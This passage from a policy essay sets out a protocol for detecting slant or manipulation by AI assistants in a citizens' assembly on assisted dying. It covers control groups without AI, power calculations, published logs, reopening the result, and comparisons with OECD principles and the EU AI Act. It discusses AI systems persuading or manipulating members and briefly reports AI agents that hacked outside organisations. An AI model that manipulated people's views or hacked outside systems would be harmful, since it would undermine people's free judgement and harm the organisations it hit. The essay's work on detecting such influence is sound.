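| Recruitment | Public lottery that also draws the reserves; published acceptance rate | Organisers or campaigners stacking the group | Selection software tested on mini-public data; the rest argued for |
| First questionnaire | Confidential answers before anyone sees the briefing | Changes that members don't notice | Tested in mini-publics |
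| Assignment to groups | Chance decides who gets which facilitators and which AI system, if any | A slant that affects some groups and not others | Tested in mini-publics for facilitators, elsewhere for AI |
| Days 1 and 2 | No AI in any group | AI framing the subject first | Argued for |
| Day 3 | Optional assistant with fixed sources, no memory, and short, slow replies | Persuasion by sheer volume, flattery | Tested elsewhere |
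| The following month | No assistant | Temporary effects of AI on the final answers | Fading tested elsewhere; the pause argued for |
| Day 4 | No AI; confidential final answers | Group pressure, AI-written reasons | Confidential answers tested in mini-publics; the rest argued for |
| Afterwards | Published logs of the assistant's answers | Errors and omissions that nobody noticed | Argued for |
| Six months later | Repeat questionnaire | Conclusions that don't last | Tested in mini-publics as a measurement; argued for as a safeguard |
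| After publication | Right to reopen the result | Faults that come to light late | Argued for |

### What happens on each day

The teacher answers the first questionnaire at home and writes down his reasons and doubts on a sheet that he keeps. During the first weekend, members read the briefing, question witnesses on both sides and discuss the subject in their groups. They can ask for more witnesses, who appear on the last day.

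On the third day, members of half the groups can question an assistant that answers from the briefing and its published sources. Its answers appear on a screen the whole group can see. Tessler and colleagues warn that one-to-one coaching by AI carries an added risk of manipulation because it builds rapport, and a shared screen should reduce that risk. Each reply has at most about 50 words and arrives after about 90 seconds, close to the limits that erased AI's lead over coached debaters. The other groups spend the same hours with a librarian and a searchable copy of the same sources, because otherwise a difference between the groups might only reflect extra study.

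Enríquez and colleagues recommend making AI help optional, having it offer several options instead of one, and requiring people to check what it produces. They also favour deliberate friction, meaning small obstacles that keep people thinking instead of accepting the first answer. The delay before each reply is one such obstacle.

Members answer the main question again that evening and then go a month without the assistant. If the earlier persuasion experiments are a guide, more than half of the assistant's effect will have faded by the last day. The month protects the final result but also makes any slant in the assistant harder to detect, so the evening answers are needed to check for one.

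On the last day, each group lists the reasons for and against that its members found important. Everyone then fills in the final questionnaire in private. The organisers let an AI system merge the 40 lists into one document only after everyone has finished, and each group checks the document against its own list. The AI could still distort the reasons, but it can't change answers people have already given.

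The organisers then publish the assistant's instructions and its full log of questions and answers, with names removed. Publication doesn't make a system safe, because, as Enríquez and colleagues point out, a manipulative system could be completely open about how it works and still undermine deliberation.

### How the groups run in parallel

There are ten teams of four facilitators, and each team looks after four groups. Each team's groups are assigned at random: one gets an assistant built on System A, one gets an assistant built on System B (a model from a different developer), and two get no assistant. The facilitators swap groups every day, so by the end each group has had all four facilitators.

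If one team privately favours legalisation, that preference therefore affects groups with and without AI about equally, and the organisers won't mistake it for an effect of the AI. They can also compare the ten sets of groups to see whether results differ between teams, but with 40 people in each set they would notice only large differences.

The groups won't stay completely separate. Members of different groups talk over lunch, a facilitator may carry an argument from one room to the next, and someone in a group without AI may consult a chatbot at home. This makes the groups more alike, so the comparison will tend to understate the assistant's effect. Organisers can ask about chatbot use in each questionnaire, but they shouldn't exclude people who report it, because the remaining members would no longer be a random sample.

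### How large a slant the comparison can detect

It is easiest to begin with a simpler design in which half the groups use System A, half use System B, and none go without AI. All the inputs are assumptions:

- There are 40 groups of 10, so 200 people use each system.
- Answers on the 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 2.5.
- The within-group correlation is 0.05, meaning that 5 percent of the variation in answers lies between groups.
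- The organisers accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size.

People who have spent four days together influence one another, so their answers carry less information than those of strangers. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

The 400 members are worth about as much as 276 people answering independently (400 / 1.45). The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two halves would vary by chance, is:

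standard error = √(2 × 2.5² × 1.45 / 200) ≈ 0.30

For a two-sided test with these error rates, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors:

smallest detectable shift = 2.8 × 0.30 ≈ 0.84 points

With 100 people in 10 groups, the standard error doubles and the smallest detectable shift is about 1.7 points. That figure is optimistic, because five groups per system give only a rough estimate of how much groups differ by chance.

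A shift of 0.84 points on this scale corresponds to 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the experiments with debaters, AI systems told to persuade moved people by about 13 points at full speed and nearly 10 when slowed down. The test could therefore probably detect an assistant that argued for one side this effectively, if the other assistant was neutral. It would usually miss a subtler slant, since a real shift of 0.4 points would produce a significant result only about one time in four. Detecting that shift with 80 percent power would take almost 1,800 people.

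Organisers shouldn't report a non-significant result as proof that the systems were fair. If the observed difference is 0.2 points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, and they should publish that range. They should also name the main question in advance, because testing five unrelated questions would give them a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

If the within-group correlation were 0.10, the smallest detectable shift would rise to just under 1 point. Organisers can detect somewhat smaller shifts by adjusting for members' first answers. If first and last answers have a correlation of 0.5 and the other inputs stay the same, the smallest detectable shift falls from 0.84 to about 0.73 points.

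### When both systems have the same slant

Comparing two AI systems can reveal only a difference between them. Suppose that without any AI or other slanted influence, the average final answer would be 5, and consider what the groups might report:

| What happened | System A | System B | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only System A pushed answers up by 1 point | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Both systems pushed answers up by 1 point | 6 | 6 | 5 |
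| The briefing pushed everyone up by 1 point | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Without the last column, organisers couldn't tell a bias shared by both systems from an effect of the briefing, because the difference between System A and System B is zero in both cases. Recruiting more people wouldn't help. Comparison with the groups without AI reveals a shared bias but not a slanted briefing, because those groups read the same briefing. To test for a slanted briefing, organisers would have to give some groups a different one.

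A shared bias is a realistic possibility, given that the six models in *DeliberationBench* influenced people in similar ways. For this reason the protocol leaves 20 groups without AI and gives each system only 10. Under the same assumptions, the smallest detectable shifts are:

| Design | System A against System B | Both systems against no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 people: 20 groups with A, 20 with B | 0.84 | Can't be tested |
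| 400 people: 10 with A, 10 with B, 20 without AI | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| 600 people: 20 groups of each kind | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The protocol makes it somewhat harder to compare the two systems with each other, which seems worthwhile if they are likely to share their biases. But combining them can hide opposite slants. If one pushes up by 1 point and the other pushes down by 1 point, the effects average out. Organisers therefore need both comparisons.

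A gap between groups with and without AI could come from manipulation, but the assistant may instead have corrected a common misunderstanding that the librarian didn't catch. Reviewers from both sides would have to read the log to find out what the assistant told people. *DeliberationBench* suggests being especially concerned about differences that benefit the company that made the model. Such a difference would be a useful warning sign in an assembly on AI regulation, but probably not in one on assisted dying.

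### Asking again and reopening the result

After six months, members answer the main question again. If the groups that used AI differed from the others at the end of day 3 but no longer do, the assistant's effect was probably temporary. If they still differ, there is more reason to examine the log, though good information can also have a lasting effect.

If everyone moves back toward their first answers, they may have forgotten good arguments or may never have been convinced. To help tell which, organisers could randomly choose half the members to reread the briefing and their own notes before they answer. If those members return to their final-day view and the others don't, forgetting is the more likely explanation. Organisers record the new answers before showing members their original ones, telling them what the log review found, and asking whether they approve of how their views changed.

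Some people won't reply. If a quarter of each group drops out, the smallest detectable gap between groups with and without AI rises from 0.84 to about 0.93 points, even if dropout is random. If people who regret their answers are less likely to reply, the results will also be biased, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that.

The right to reopen the result needs rules that the board publishes before the first session. It could require a review in any of these cases:

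- The groups with and without AI differ significantly on the main question.
- Reviewers from both sides agree that the assistant or the briefing contained a serious error or omission.
- The majority view has reversed after six months, by more than a margin set in advance.
- A fifth of the members ask for a review.

A review wouldn't automatically cancel the result, because a significant difference can arise by chance. If the reviewers found a fault in the assistant, organisers could treat the answers from the 20 groups without AI as the provisional result. A fault in the briefing would affect every group, so organisers would have to correct it and reconvene the groups. Ireland's assembly had no comparable fallback after its recruitment failure.

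A losing side could use reviews to delay a decision indefinitely, so the rules should allow only one review unless new evidence appears. Governments should also wait for the repeat questionnaire before doing anything they can't easily undo.

### What the protection costs

At the earlier rates of $500 per member and $1,500 to $3,000 a day per professional facilitator, paying 400 members and 40 facilitators for four days would cost $440,000 to $680,000. That excludes venues, travel, witnesses, software and evaluation. But any 400-person event with professional facilitators would have most of these costs. Assigning groups by lot is almost free, and a repeat questionnaire costs little compared with four days of meetings. The 600-person version is the expensive improvement, adding $220,000 to $340,000.

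A town that can afford only 100 members shouldn't spend much on trying to detect slant in the assistant, since with so few people it would find only enormous slants. It would do better to leave out the assistant or use one that has already done well in a larger event on the same question.

The protocol also involves few people compared with the public it represents. Enríquez and colleagues describe a choice between meaningful deliberation for a few people and superficial participation for many, and they see AI as a way to avoid it. Slow consultation can also be a drawback. Tessler and colleagues recount how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States helped to redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Medical practitioners and patient groups praised the new system, but the process took 20 years. Six months is a short delay by comparison, though it still matters to someone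 who is dying. If an assistant does well in a 400-person event, organisers could then offer that assistant to thousands of people and keep a random sample without AI as a continuing check.

Some members will find the rules paternalistic. The teacher is an adult who uses chatbots at home, and he may reasonably ask why he has to wait 90 seconds for 50 words. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that enforces norms, which risks paternalism, from AI that helps people meet norms they already accept. By that standard, organisers should explain the limits before people agree to take part, apply them only to the official assistant, and let anyone who needs a longer explanation get one from a librarian. These steps answer much of the objection but not all of it, because the members agreed to the rules without helping to write them.

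A deeper problem is that organisers can't design a procedure that is neutral between all views of good reflection. *DeliberationBench* acknowledges that deliberative polling is rooted in Western liberal democratic traditions, which may assume a moral baseline that communitarian or Confucian traditions, for example, don't share. Private questionnaires and an emphasis on individual judgement could seem strange to someone who believes that families should settle such questions together. Organisers can let members raise these objections and publish their criticism with the result.

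Members of the 20 groups without AI also lose a useful tool. A chatbot with fixed sources helped Californians answer questions about ballot measures more accurately. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which AI-suggested rephrasings improved conversations between political opponents without shifting their policy attitudes. Organisers should still provide translation, text-to-speech and simplified language in every group, and have people check the translations. The study would then compare groups with and without an assistant, rather than AI with no AI at all, but excluding people who need such help would be worse. Everyone else in those groups gives up the assistant for one day and can use it after the final questionnaire.

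The hardest problem is the power of whoever runs the safeguards, because they choose the two AI systems, set the margin for reopening and analyse the results. A captured board could pick two models with the same slant, or a test too weak to find anything. Splitting the work makes this harder. The sponsor can pay for the event but have no say in its rules, and one team can run it while others analyse the data. Campaigns on opposite sides could each nominate an analyst, who would receive the same anonymised answers and follow a plan published in advance. Someone still has to decide which campaigns qualify. The protocol can't remove that power, but it gives outsiders material to challenge how people use it.

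### Comparison with the OECD principles

The best-known general standard for mini-publics comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Chwalisz's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* sets out 11 principles based on evidence from close to 300 cases and a public consultation in 2020. DemocracyNext built its guide for organisers on these principles.

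The protocol follows most of the principles. The principles call for a neutral question, random selection and a coordinating team that is independent of the authority commissioning the event. They recommend at least four full days of in-person meetings, with time to reflect in between, and members can choose some of the experts. The commissioning authority should also commit publicly to responding to the recommendations or acting on them.

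The protocol departs from the principles in one place and needs care to satisfy them in another. Chwalisz expects members to find common ground for collective recommendations, while the protocol produces individual answers and lists of reasons. A government that wanted a recommendation could ask for one after the final questionnaire, when the request could no longer influence the confidential answers. The principles also say that small-group discussions should be private, which rules out publishing everything. Organisers can publish a log of factual questions to the assistant if they remove names and personal details, but a question about a rare illness could still identify the person who asked it. Members should be able to have such entries withheld, with a note that an entry is missing.

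The principles are weaker at detecting influence. They recommend that every event have an anonymous evaluation in which members judge, for example, the diversity of the information and the independence of the facilitators. Members can report a bullying facilitator, but they are much less likely to notice a missing argument or a change in their own views. The OECD describes independent evaluation as the most comprehensive and reliable kind, yet the principles recommend it only for some events, particularly long ones. The principles don't mention AI, and without comparison groups, an independent evaluator would struggle to separate AI's influence from the briefing's.

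### Comparison with the EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans the sale, supply or use of certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A revision in July 2026 added other bans but left this one unchanged, as shown by the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

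The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans are non-binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes. Part of the guidance seems to fit value reflection well. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission considers that the ban on subliminal techniques also covers influence on how people form values and opinions. The Commission also applies the ban to unintended manipulation, unless the effect was incidental and the company took suitable precautions.

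The requirement of significant harm makes the ban much narrower. The guidelines recognise financial, physical and psychological harm, and regulators must consider how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is. Suppose a slanted assistant moved the teacher's answer from 2 to 7. He would have changed his mind about a law, but he would struggle to show that he had lost money or suffered an injury. A lawyer might argue that the harm would fall on future patients, but would then have to show that the assistant caused harm to a particular group of people through hundreds of confidential answers and an act of parliament.

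The ban also allows what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system probably qualifies if it operates transparently, helps people give free and informed consent, and complies with other relevant laws. An assistant that identified itself as AI and made only true statements would look lawful, even if it chose them selectively.

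The Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so it might not cover an experiment with a deliberately slanted assistant. Participants would then have to rely on research ethics rules and other laws for protection. A mini-public that advises a government would have difficulty claiming this exemption, because research isn't its only purpose.

The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). If organisers used a chatbot made by the same company as its underlying model, the Commission's AI Office would be responsible for enforcement, and members could complain to it directly. If the organisers built an assistant on someone else's model, a national authority would normally be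 responsible. Chatbots must now tell users that they are dealing with AI, and developers of the most advanced models must address the risk of harmful manipulation.

Penalties can be severe. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a newer ban in the same article of the AI Act, on sexual images made without consent, as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But regulators have had little time to show how they will interpret the manipulation ban. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, written before August, mentions no formal enforcement action over prohibited practices. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an October investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but over AI agents that hacked outside organisations.

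An assembly could follow all the OECD principles, use an assistant that complies with the AI Act, and still nudge every member in the same direction. Neither set of rules requires groups without AI, limits on the length and speed of replies, a repeat questionnaire or a right to reopen the result. The AI Act also doesn't cover a human facilitator's bias or a slanted briefing written by people. Organisers can adopt the missing safeguards voluntarily, but a sponsor who dislikes them can refuse to pay for them. A government could instead write them into the law or decree that sets up the assembly, as the German-speaking region of Belgium did with its parliament's duty to give reasons when it rejects recommendations.
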